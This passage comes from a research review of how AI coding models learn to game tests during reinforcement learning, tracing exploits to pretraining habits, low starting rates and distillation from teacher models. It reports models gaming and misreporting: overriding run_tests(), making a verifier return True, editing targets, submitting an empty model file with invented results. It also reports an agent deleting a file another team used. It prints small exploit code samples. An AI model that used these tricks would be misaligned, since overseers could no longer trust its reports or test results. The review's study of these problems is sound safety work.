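Instructions did not always prevent mocking. One project told Claude never to mock anything except the language model, but two of the five commits there in which agents added mocks seemed to mock something else. Hora and Robbes quote a post by Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, complaining that the model sometimes used a mock when the real object would have worked.

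These figures do not distinguish harmless mocks from ones that defeat the test, because the researchers searched for names and did not examine what each mock replaced. The other commits cannot be assumed to be purely human work either, since a developer can paste in generated code or accept an automatic completion without leaving a trace. If the higher rate among agents is real, it is hard to explain by saying that they simply copy people. Reinforcement learning on tests might have raised the rate, but so might the kinds of task that developers hand to agents.

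### Stubs, constants and "Fake It"

Developers often write a function's outline before its contents. There are two common ways to leave such a stub:

```python
def export_pdf(report):
    raise NotImplementedError

def is_valid(order):
    return True    # TODO: check stock and address
```

The first stops the program with an error and will fail almost any test that calls it. The second lets the rest of the program run, which is convenient during development, and passes every test that uses a valid order. A reward based on tests would favour the second, although both are equally unfinished.

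Returning a constant even has a respected place in programming teaching. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test first and then just enough code to pass it. Beck's book *Test-Driven Development: By Example* (2003) includes a step called "Fake It", in which the programmer first returns the expected answer and then replaces the constant with a real calculation:

```python
def test_area():
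    assert area(3, 4) == 12

def area(width, height):    # first version
    return 12

def area(width, height):    # later version
    return width * height
```

Returning a constant confirms that the test works and gives the programmer a small, safe step to build on. A second test, such as `area(2, 5) == 10`, can then force the programmer to write the general version. In reinforcement learning, the tests stay the same and the model is rewarded as soon as they pass. If the only test is `area(3, 4) == 12`, returning 12 earns full reward, and the model gets nothing more for writing the general version. With more tests, the same approach turns into a lookup table, as in the grid-colouring hack that Deng and colleagues found.

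Repositories probably contain few clear examples of the first version, since a programmer may replace the constant within minutes and commit only the finished function. Test-driven development also seems to be uncommon. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub projects in which developers mostly did not update tests and code together. A model is more likely to have learned this step from books, tutorials and blog posts, where the constant appears with an explanation.

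Developers often label shortcuts of this kind. Researchers use the term "self-admitted technical debt" for code that its author marks as temporary or inadequate, usually in a comment like the "TODO" above. Their studies have tended to exclude test code, so it is hard to say how often developers admit to shortcuts in tests. Models that cheat leave similar comments. In one set of solutions in *hacktrace* (2026), which trains detectors for reward hacking in generated code, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut. A model could have learned this from human comments about unfinished work. But models trained as assistants also tend to explain whatever code they write, so the comments are only weak evidence that the habit came from human code.

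### Swallowing exceptions

When a Python program meets an error, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless some code catches it. Catching an exception and doing nothing is sometimes right, for example when a program tries to delete a temporary file that may already be gone. The same pattern in a test can hide any failure:

```python
def test_distance():
    try:
        assert to_metres("12 km") == 12000
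    except Exception:
        pass
```

A failed assertion in Python raises an exception, so this test catches it and always passes. A Java version that caught `Exception` would still fail, because Java puts assertion failures in a separate category. A habit that does little damage in one language can therefore become an exploit in another.

Empty handlers also appear in sound tests. Pinto and colleagues reproduce such a test from Gson, Google's library for converting Java objects to text. The test gives a constructor an invalid value, which should cause an error. An empty handler catches that error, and the line before the handler makes the test fail if no error occurs. A model that reproduced the general shape of this test but left out that line would write a test that passes whether or not the program rejects the value.

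### From a habit in the corpus to an exploit in training

All of these habits could plausibly raise the prior of a related exploit, but a ranking of the exploits by how common each habit is would depend heavily on the denominator. The 271 repairs in which developers removed an assertion are 1.6% of all the test changes that Pinto and colleagues recorded, but 24% of the repairs. A training prompt that shows a failing test and asks for a fix is more like a repair. A prompt that asks for a function from scratch resembles neither a repair nor a test change in general, because there is no existing test to weaken. In the LeetCode environment that Deng and colleagues used, the more relevant habit is adding a small test function after a solution.

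Much of the code used for pretraining consists of files as they stood on a particular day, without their history. These files don't show deleted tests, but they do show skipped tests for as long as they remain skipped, so longer skips are more likely to appear in the training data. Figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect. The 1,251 tests that stayed disabled had been disabled for an average of about 797 days, or roughly a million days in total, compared with only about 190,000 days in total for the tests that developers eventually re-enabled or deleted. On a typical day, then, more than 80% of the disabled tests in these systems would be ones that nobody returned to during the study. Most developers may intend a skip to be temporary, but most of the skips in training data drawn from these files would be ones that became permanent.

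Some exploits have no common human counterpart. Two examples from the experiments by Hu and colleagues are ending the test process early and adding a configuration file that hides failures. People do end scripts with a success code and write configuration files that change how test results appear, but they have little reason to use either to hide a failure, since they would only be misleading themselves or their colleagues. A model can learn the parts of these exploits from human code, but it has to combine them for a new purpose. It may do so by chance or by drawing on text that describes how the testing tool works.

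Data attribution could provide more direct evidence. It estimates which training examples produced a given behaviour, for instance by calculating how much the model's output would change if one example were given more weight. No published study appears to have traced a coding exploit to particular pretraining text, and existing work looks at later stages of training. The simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their runs traces the spread of hacking only to reinforcement learning prompts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is about attribution to reinforcement learning rollouts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to find the post-training examples behind undesirable behaviour, then checks the result by changing the data and retraining.

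That last check matters most, but it is hard to carry out for pretraining. Researchers would need to train two models on the same corpus, with the skipped tests or self-defeating mocks removed from one copy, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Using small models would make this practical, although a filter would miss some examples and the model might still piece the habit together from other code. Hu and colleagues took a step in this direction by adding synthetic documents to their models' training, but those documents describe a testing environment and aren't ordinary repository code. For now, the argument that human coding habits lead to exploits rests on the resemblance between the two. It is strongest for constants, stubs and mocks, where honest and dishonest code can be almost identical, and weakest for deleted tests and early exits.

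Agents are also writing a growing share of the corpus. In the repositories that Hora and Robbes studied, agents made 9% of all mock commits, and 19% in repositories created in 2025. The share across GitHub is surely lower, since the researchers chose projects that were set up for agents. Many of these agents ran on models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so any testing shortcuts the models learned there can enter the repositories that developers use to train new models. A model pretrained on this code could acquire an exploit from other models' work even without deliberate distillation.

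## Do models already produce exploits before reinforcement learning?

If models pick up exploits from their earlier training, they should sometimes produce them before reinforcement learning begins. In one coding environment, a small model exploited or tried to exploit the tests in fewer than one in a thousand answers before reinforcement learning, which then made the exploit its usual response. In another environment, larger models from the same family hardly learned to hack unless the prompt asked them to. Released models also differ widely in how often they cheat, but they have been through every stage of training, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed.

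### The run_tests() environment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to solve LeetCode problems without reasoning before it answered. They instructed it in the system prompt to write correct, efficient Python that passes all tests. The user prompt contained a problem with its examples and constraints, the name of the method to write, and a note that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. It did not include this function's definition or any indication that the model could redefine it. This loophole, the prompt wording and the reward were the same as those in Deng and colleagues' work.

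To leave the model room to improve, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem from Qwen3-4B and dropped the problems it always solved. This left 1,230 medium and hard problems, of which they used 992 for training. The model's starting accuracy on the 1,230 problems was about 20%. A solution gets 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid Python, so a successful exploit gets the same reward as a correct solution.

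Wong and colleagues count a response as reward hacking if the code passes the model's own `run_tests()` but fails the real tests. If the code fails even the model's own tests, it counts as an attempt. Correct solutions that come with a replacement test function form a separate category. Some of the replacement functions do nothing at all. Others print results without checking them, test only the simple examples from the problem statement, or expect the same wrong answers that the solution gives. An invented example shows how ordinary such code can look:

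```python
class Solution:
    def largestGap(self, nums):
        return max(nums) - min(nums)

def run_tests():
    s = Solution()
    print("Test 1:", s.largestGap([1, 2, 4]))
```

The method should return the largest gap between neighbouring values, which is 2 here, but it returns 3. The test function prints the 3 without comparing it with anything, so no error occurs and the wrong solution earns full reward. Programmers often write functions like this to look at their program's output.

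In an earlier version of the environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers before training. With 256 rollouts per step, that rate would produce one such answer every four or five steps, although some would be failed attempts that earned no reward for passing. A few thousand ordinary samples from the starting model would probably include an example, though a few hundred might not. This exploit therefore seems to come mainly from the prior.

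The exploit became common after about 80 to 100 steps of training. By the end of the 200-step runs, the model hacked in about 79% of its answers to held-out problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. A control model trained without the loophole stayed near 0%. The later experiments used ten runs of 400 steps, each with the problems in a different order, and exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in all ten. For evaluation, Wong and colleagues gave the test function one of eleven other names, so a model that had only memorised the name `run_tests` would not succeed.

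The control shows that practice on these problems does not produce the exploit by itself. It leaves open where the first exploit came from, because a rare behaviour that earns nothing extra has no reason to spread. In the earlier version, the control prompt also left out any mention of an evaluation function, so the two conditions differed in wording as well as in what they rewarded. Wong and colleagues list the origin of such behaviours as an open problem. They would like to know how environments that bring out behaviours "seeded by pre- or midtraining" differ from those that produce entirely new ones. (Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.)

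Their medical chat environment involves sycophancy, a much more familiar habit. A patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half of the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's mistake. Qwen3-4B already agreed with some of the wrong suggestions before training, and it gradually did so more often during training, even though a correct answer earned twice as much.

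### Whether the prompt confused the model

The low starting rate is evidence against the possibility that the model read the sentence about `run_tests()` as a request to write that function, since a model that did so should have written it often from the beginning. If the model did read it that way, it was following a confusing instruction, and calling the result an exploit would be misleading.

The researchers also tried two clearer prompts in the earlier version. The first was meant to make clear that the evaluation function should raise an error when an answer is wrong, so that the model could no longer write a function that only prints results because it misunderstood the task. The second was meant to make clear that defining the function would override the evaluation. The model still learned to hack in fewer than 200 steps with both prompts, but with the first, the hacking rate reached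 only about 21%. Some of the hacking under the original prompt may therefore have come from confusion about how tests report failure, though the researchers ran each variant only once, so the difference could also be chance. The second prompt tells the model about the loophole, so its result cannot show whether the model would have found the loophole unaided.

Two other loopholes had higher starting rates. In both, the prompt showed the model an evaluation function and asked it to return the function along with its solution, which gave it a chance to change the tests. The starting model sometimes altered the function or left it out, and so did the control model. Some of these changes may have been mistakes, and the researchers found them hard to classify. They concentrated on `run_tests()` partly because the starting model almost never exploited it, so the 0.09% rate for that exploit would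 be a poor estimate of how often models exploit tests in general.

The prompt can also raise the starting rate by encouraging shortcuts. In Deng and colleagues' second environment, a program could earn full reward by passing only the visible examples. The prompt asked for "the most minimalist" code that would pass the examples shown, and ended by asking the model to make it as easy as possible. A model that only returns the expected answers for those examples is cheating, but it is also following part of the instructions. Changing either the model or the prompt can therefore change the starting rate.

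In another experiment, the researchers used the real tests to identify every successful exploit and dropped it from training, so that no update could reinforce it. Attempts to replace the test function still became more common, and successful exploits rose slowly to 0.9%. The most likely reason is that correct solutions with their own `run_tests()` stayed in the training data. These solutions earned full reward, so the updates reinforced the test function along with the rest of the code. A harmless habit from the prior can therefore grow through correct solutions and make a later exploit more likely. When the researchers penalised successful exploits instead of dropping them, the hacking rate stayed near zero.

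### The same exploit with easier problems

The starting rate alone does not determine whether an exploit will take over. Wong and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 992 easiest problems in their collection, which raised the model's starting accuracy to 49%. Only six of the ten runs ended in hacking, compared with all ten on the standard problems, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little.

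Correct answers may compete with the exploit, which would fit how GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If a model can often solve a problem honestly, replacing the tests earns it less additional reward. The starting rates may also have differed, since a model might be more inclined to write its own tests when it is struggling. Either way, the starting model had the same knowledge of Python and test functions in both cases, and this knowledge did not make hacking inevitable.

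Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easiest to hardest made hacking dominant earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit. Easier problems may therefore protect against hacking only while the model is still training on them.

### Exploits that models rarely find

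EleutherAI used a wider range of exploits in an environment called djinn. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier (the program that checks an answer). A secure verifier checks whether the answer is correct. The simplest exploits require only a particular piece of text in a comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to a case with a known answer. Each problem description contains hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that make it possible in principle to work out the exploit.

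EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It gave them either one attempt or several attempts with feedback, and it varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. None of these changes produced a high hacking rate without an instruction to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers. In one example run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates how often the model used the intended exploits, because some flawed verifiers had too few tests and passed programs that had bugs but no deliberate exploit.

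Qwen3-4B is smaller than either of these models, yet it learned the `run_tests()` exploit within about 100 steps. The environments differ in at least two ways that could explain this. In the LeetCode environment, one exploit works on every problem, so success on one problem makes the same trick more likely on the others. In djinn, learning to get past one verifier may not help with the other 25. The LeetCode exploit is also closer to ordinary code than many djinn exploits are. Programmers often add a test function after a solution, but they have little reason to put arbitrary text in a comment to satisfy a checker. The prior for many djinn exploits could therefore be far below 0.09%, and the hints would help only if the model used them.

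Supervised fine-tuning gave a clearer comparison between model families. EleutherAI fine-tuned two Qwen3 models and two models from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS family on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, missed many of the exploits and often wrote faulty code when it tried to solve the problems without exploits.

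The two models scored equally when asked to find exploits, which suggests that they had similar ability to find them. They differed in how readily they used that ability without being asked, which also affects how often a model exploits at the start of an ordinary training run. In most cases, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. In a few cases, such as replacing a function with a mock, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed some ability to find the exploit only after fine-tuning.

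These rates come from models that had just been trained on several hundred exploits, so they measure how far a small amount of training on some exploits spreads to others, not how often the models hacked before that training. EleutherAI speculates that the Qwen3 models learned to hack so slowly in reinforcement learning because hacking spreads less easily in them. Deng and colleagues did see hacking spread between problems in Qwen3 models, but those problems all had the same loophole. The two results are compatible if Qwen3 models readily reuse an exploit that has worked but seldom try different ones.

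### What family differences say about priors

Differences between model families show that the starting model matters. For example, when Khalifa and colleagues skipped the contaminated fine-tuning, only two of their eight models learned to hack. It is much harder to say which part of a model's history is responsible. GPT-OSS might be more prone to hacking than Qwen3 because it was trained on more code that works around tests, or on another model's outputs that contained exploits. Its own reinforcement learning might also have included flawed tests and rewarded it for exploiting them. OpenAI and Alibaba have not published the training data that would help to distinguish these explanations.

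The same problem affects Qwen3-4B's 0.09% figure. Alibaba had already trained the model to follow instructions and reason before the experiment began, so its starting rate reflects both pretraining and this later training, which could have raised or lowered it. Sampling from the pretrained-only version would help, but that version might respond to the prompt very differently. It might continue the text with another LeetCode problem, or add tests because web pages with code often include them.

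Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining had very different exploit rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and building data pipelines, using a command line and Python. The prompts did not mention cheating or monitoring. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%, the highest of the 13. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with invented results.

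Pretraining cannot explain this gap, because both models had the same pretraining. Thaman describes the comparison as observational, since the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. The counts are probably also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts once, the total is 180 tasks, and the two percentages would match one exploit by V3 and 25 by R1-Zero.

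Without a result for the pretrained model, the comparison also leaves two explanations open. Reinforcement learning may have made a rare behaviour common in R1-Zero. Alternatively, the pretrained model may already have taken shortcuts fairly often, and supervised fine-tuning may have suppressed them in V3. In that case, V3's low rate would underestimate the tendency to take shortcuts that came from pretraining.

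### Comparisons of released models

Comparisons of released models cover many more systems but control for even less. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments that stated or implied that they should work honestly, but that each offered a way to cheat. In the software engineering tasks, the agent had to fix a bug in a code repository whose version history already contained the fix, and looking for that fix counted as cheating. The overall score averages ten categories, which also include mathematics, creative writing and board games.

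| Agent | Cheating in software engineering | Overall cheating score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

A model's general tendency to cheat did not reliably predict its behaviour on code. GPT-6 Sol had one of the higher overall cheating scores but never looked for the existing fix in the software tasks. Models from the same developer also differed, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 35 percentage points higher overall than Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol 25 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. These scores should not be treated as a property of a company's pretraining data, particularly since developers may deliberately train against cheating.

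The agent program, which supplies the model's tools and instructions, also had a large effect. Phan and colleagues ran each of six models in its developer's agent program and in a general-purpose one. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% in its developer's program to 96.6% in the general-purpose one, although its parameters were the same. Telling the agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

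*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a second comparison with different results. The safety company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests cover much more than coding exploits. In one, an agent that had to free space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was using. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate is consistent with its overall CheatBench score but far above its 5% in software engineering.

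A low score can also mean that a test missed the cheating or did not offer the right opportunity to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity evaluations whose reported results are lower bounds, because an automated monitor may have missed some cases. Thaman found that models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder versions. Developers may have suppressed exploits on tasks that models can manage honestly, without removing the models' ability to produce them.

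Phan and colleagues also measured separately how often models found an opportunity to cheat and how often they then took it. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and they cheated less often after finding one. The newer models therefore seem to explore their surroundings more thoroughly and to be more likely to use what they find. Either change would make the first exploit appear earlier in a new training run. A developer could find out which stage of training produced these changes by running the same tasks on copies of one model saved at each stage. Short coding problems like those in the `run_tests()` environment would probably work best, since a model fresh from pretraining may be unable to operate an agent's tools.

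## Can exploits be inherited from a teacher model or from test-filtered data?

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions, and they usually keep only the solutions that pass the tests. If the stronger model sometimes cheats, the exploits that pass the tests stay in the data. In one controlled experiment, about 190 such exploits among 15,599 examples were enough to make a model that had not learned to hack do so almost every time. The same data did not have this effect on other models. A tendency to exploit tests may also pass through data that contains no exploits, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

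### From teacher to student

To distil coding skills into a student model, a developer has a teacher model write one or more solutions to each problem in a set, often with its reasoning. The developer then runs the tests and discards the solutions that fail, a form of rejection sampling. The student trains on the remaining solutions, and the update raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's next token at each position. A model can also act as its own teacher by generating many solutions and training on those that pass.

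Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions or on test-filtered data can introduce an exploit without any exploration by the student, because it raises the probability of every solution in the data, including ones the student would almost never have written. GRPO, by contrast, can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it.

Student models pick up a teacher's working methods as well as its answers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on Claude's trajectories (records of its actions and their results). On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the student used every type of action the teacher used, but favored some of them more heavily than the teacher did. Their more detailed patterns of tool use overlapped by only about 20%. The comparison did not cover exploits, but a student could learn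 an action such as editing a test file in the same way.

### What a test filter does to the share of exploits

Suppose that a teacher makes N attempts at a problem. A fraction h of them are exploits that pass the tests, a fraction s are honest solutions that pass, and the rest fail. The filter removes only the failures, so it leaves Nh exploits and Ns honest solutions. The share of exploits in the filtered data is therefore

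Nh / (Nh + Ns) = h / (h + s).

Filtering keeps the ratio of exploits to honest solutions the same, but it removes the failures that had diluted both. On hard problems most attempts are failures, so the exploits become much more concentrated. With an exploit rate of 1%, the formula gives these shares:

| Honest success rate (s) | Exploits among passing solutions |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
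| 20% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 100% |

The difference between easy and hard problems may be larger, because a teacher may cheat more when it can't find an honest solution. If the exploit rate rose to 4% on a problem with an honest success rate of 5%, exploits would make up 44% of the solutions that pass.

The overall share of exploits also depends on how the developer selects from the passing solutions. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy problems (s = 90%) and hard ones (s = 5%). The model makes 100 attempts at each problem, and 1% of attempts are exploits. On average, 91 attempts pass on an easy problem and six on a hard one, including one exploit in each case. If the developer keeps every passing solution, exploits make up about 2% of the data. If the developer keeps one random passing solution per problem, the share rises to about 9%, because hard problems then count as much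 as easy ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that developers can filter, rebalance and reuse a teacher's recorded trajectories. Rebalancing towards hard problems is a sensible way to teach difficult skills, but it also adds exploits, and reusing the data passes the same exploits to every student.

Fine-tuning moves the student's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. A student that matched those frequencies perfectly would exploit the hard problems about 17% of the time, even though its teacher did so only 1% of the time. Real students match them less closely and make mistakes of their own, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of their exploit rate at the start of reinforcement learning.

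Some exploits are easier to filter out than others. If the developer restores the original test files before running them, a solution that works only by overwriting those files will fail, but a lookup table of expected answers will still pass.

### Exploits from o4-mini

Khalifa and colleagues built their Countdown-Code environment partly to measure this kind of inheritance. In the prompt, they ask the model to return edited versions of both the problem file, `solution.py`, and the checking file, `test.py`, and explain that it earns a reward only if the test passes and the format is right. The model has to write out the test file even when it has no reason to change it, which makes tampering unusually easy.

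The dataset started as about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning. When o4-mini could not find a correct expression, it occasionally changed the checking function or made it return `True`. The filter ran the test file as o4-mini had returned it, so these exploits passed. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that the filter kept were exploits. Because more than 97% of the attempts passed, filtering can hardly have raised this share, so o4-mini's original exploit rate must also have been about 1.2%. If o4-mini had often failed the task, the same exploit rate would have left a much larger share of exploits in the filtered data.

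Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without any fine-tuning, while the other six models got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on the filtered data for five epochs (passes through the data) before the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

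The models that learned the exploit all started with a hacking rate close to zero and learned it within 100 steps. With 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem, a student that copied the 1.2% rate exactly would produce about three exploits in the first step, but that rate would look like zero on a training curve. The first exploit therefore probably came almost immediately, and most of the delay before hacking became common was probably the time reinforcement took to make it more frequent.

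The strongest evidence that the exploits came from the teacher is still the run with cleaned fine-tuning data, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack. It also solved about 78% of the problems legitimately, the best result of any condition. The exploits were such a small part of the original data that removing them left the model with almost the same practice at the real task.

Llama-3.1-8B's resistance is harder to explain. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining or later training are responsible. The model may not have learned the exploit during fine-tuning, or it may have learned it but found honest solutions often enough that the exploit added little reward. Counting exploits in several thousand samples taken just before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these two possibilities.

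Model size may not explain the other differences either. The researchers trained all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the weights. The strong effect in two of the larger models could come from their size, the training method or both.

### How much contamination a student needs

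Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had resisted because they were trained on too few exploits. They made datasets of exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. To change the share, they replaced honest solutions with exploits, and they kept the amount of training the same. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with three models of about 3 billion parameters.

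In all three models, hacking rose most slowly with 5% contamination. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% at every contamination level, so contamination affected only how soon it got there. Contamination also affected the final rate for the other two models. With 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher levels.

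The share of exploits in the dataset seems to matter more than their number. The 5% dataset contained only 100 exploits, compared with roughly 190 in the full dataset, yet Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on it. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on deliberately poisoned data, in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough whatever the dataset's size. But the smaller dataset also gave the model much less practice at honest solutions, which could have made it more likely to use the exploit during reinforcement learning. Comparing the 5%, 10% and 20% datasets avoids most of this problem because each contained 2,000 examples. The 20% dataset needed 400 exploits, about twice as many as the original data contained, so the researchers must have repeated some or obtained more, but it is unclear which.

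A mostly honest teacher may even reduce hacking in a model that would have found an exploit on its own. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, compared with 19% for Qwen2.5-3B after training on the dataset with 5% exploits. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from different evaluations. A simple explanation is that the honest examples teach the model to solve the task, so the exploit adds less reward.

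### Starting from different mixtures

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how the initial share of exploits affects reinforcement learning. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) They call the probability that the verifier accepts a response p, and the share of accepted responses that are exploits q. In an idealised version of training, with exact gradients and continuous updates, the log odds of an accepted response being an exploit, z = log(q / (1 − q)), change at the rate

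dz/dt = p(1 − p) [ (g_H − g_G) · (g_G − g_N) + q ‖g_H − g_G‖² ].

Here g_G, g_H and g_N are the average gradients of log probability for correct responses, exploits and rejected responses. Each gives the direction to change the model's parameters to make that kind of response more likely. The term with q is never negative, and it grows with the share of exploits if the gradients stay the same. The other term depends on whether learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. It can be negative, so exploits can become less likely relative to correct responses even if they are present from the start.

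Moya and colleagues set q directly in a toy problem where a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses. They kept the initial acceptance rate at two thirds and varied only the initial share of exploits. At 10%, correctness improved throughout the recorded training. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. In this setting, the initial share alone determined whether training on the flawed reward helped or harmed the policy.

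Their language model experiment is closer to distillation but much less clear on this point. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and an incorrect beginning, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, then added examples that copied the hint. From there, they fine-tuned it further on each of two data mixtures, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five random seeds for each mixture.

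| Fine-tuning mixture (correct / exploit / rejected) | Correct before GRPO | Correct after GRPO | Exploits among accepted, before | Exploits among accepted, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 31.2% | 0.5% | 61.2% | 99.5% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 30.5% | 2.2% | 56.2% | 97.8% |

Exploits took over with both mixtures, but the runs do not show how the mixture affected this. Moya and colleagues point out that changing the mixture also changes the gradients the model has learned, which affect the growth of exploits too. The mixtures were also a poor test of contamination, since both contained equal numbers of correct solutions and exploits, and a test filter would have left a 50% share of exploits in either one. Each mixture produced only one fine-tuned model, so the five seeds measure variation in reinforcement learning but not in fine-tuning. By the end, almost every accepted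 response was an exploit, which left little room for the mixtures to differ.

### Different exploits with and without a teacher

The form of the exploit in Countdown-Code also fits inheritance. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on o4-mini's data, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. In one problem, both had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. Simplified versions of their answers look like this:

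```python
# With the teacher's data: test.py
def verify_solution(numbers, target, expr):
    return True

# Without it: solution.py
target = 175                # originally 57
expr = "96+83+6-10"
```

The 7-billion-parameter model replaced the check in practically all of its exploits, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The smaller model never changed the check but always changed the target to a number it could reach, and in about 7% of cases it changed the source numbers too. In the example above, it tried three expressions, failed each time, and suggested that the problem might contain an error. It then settled for 175, which it wrongly called the closest value it had found, and edited the target to match. A model can reach this exploit by adding one change to an honest attempt, without needing the idea of attacking a test.

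The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison does not prove that the teacher's data determined the form of the exploits. A better test would compare one model's exploits with and without that data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which also learned to hack without fine-tuning, would be a suitable candidate.

Sampling temperature at evaluation also affected the two models differently. At temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token, the 7-billion-parameter model hacked in 96.3% of its answers, compared with 85.0% at temperature 1. The smaller model's rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. Khalifa and colleagues think that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the larger model's probability on a single stereotyped response. But a fully concentrated policy would behave almost the same at both temperatures. The rates would also fit a larger model whose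 most likely answer is the exploit on nearly every problem but that sometimes samples something else, and a smaller model that almost always hacks on some problems and almost never on others.

### Honest answers with hack-related reasoning

A teacher's data may still influence a student towards hacking after the exploits are removed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, so an ordinary test filter would have kept only exploits, as in the last row of the table of filtered shares. Azarbal and colleagues instead kept only honest solutions.

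In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o-mini in the system prompt to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before fine-tuning. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, hacking decreased.

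The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one, a test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. The reasoning raised the option of adding a condition to work around the error, but the final function was correct. Training on such an example rewards the honest code, but it also trains the model to reason about special cases that nobody asked for.

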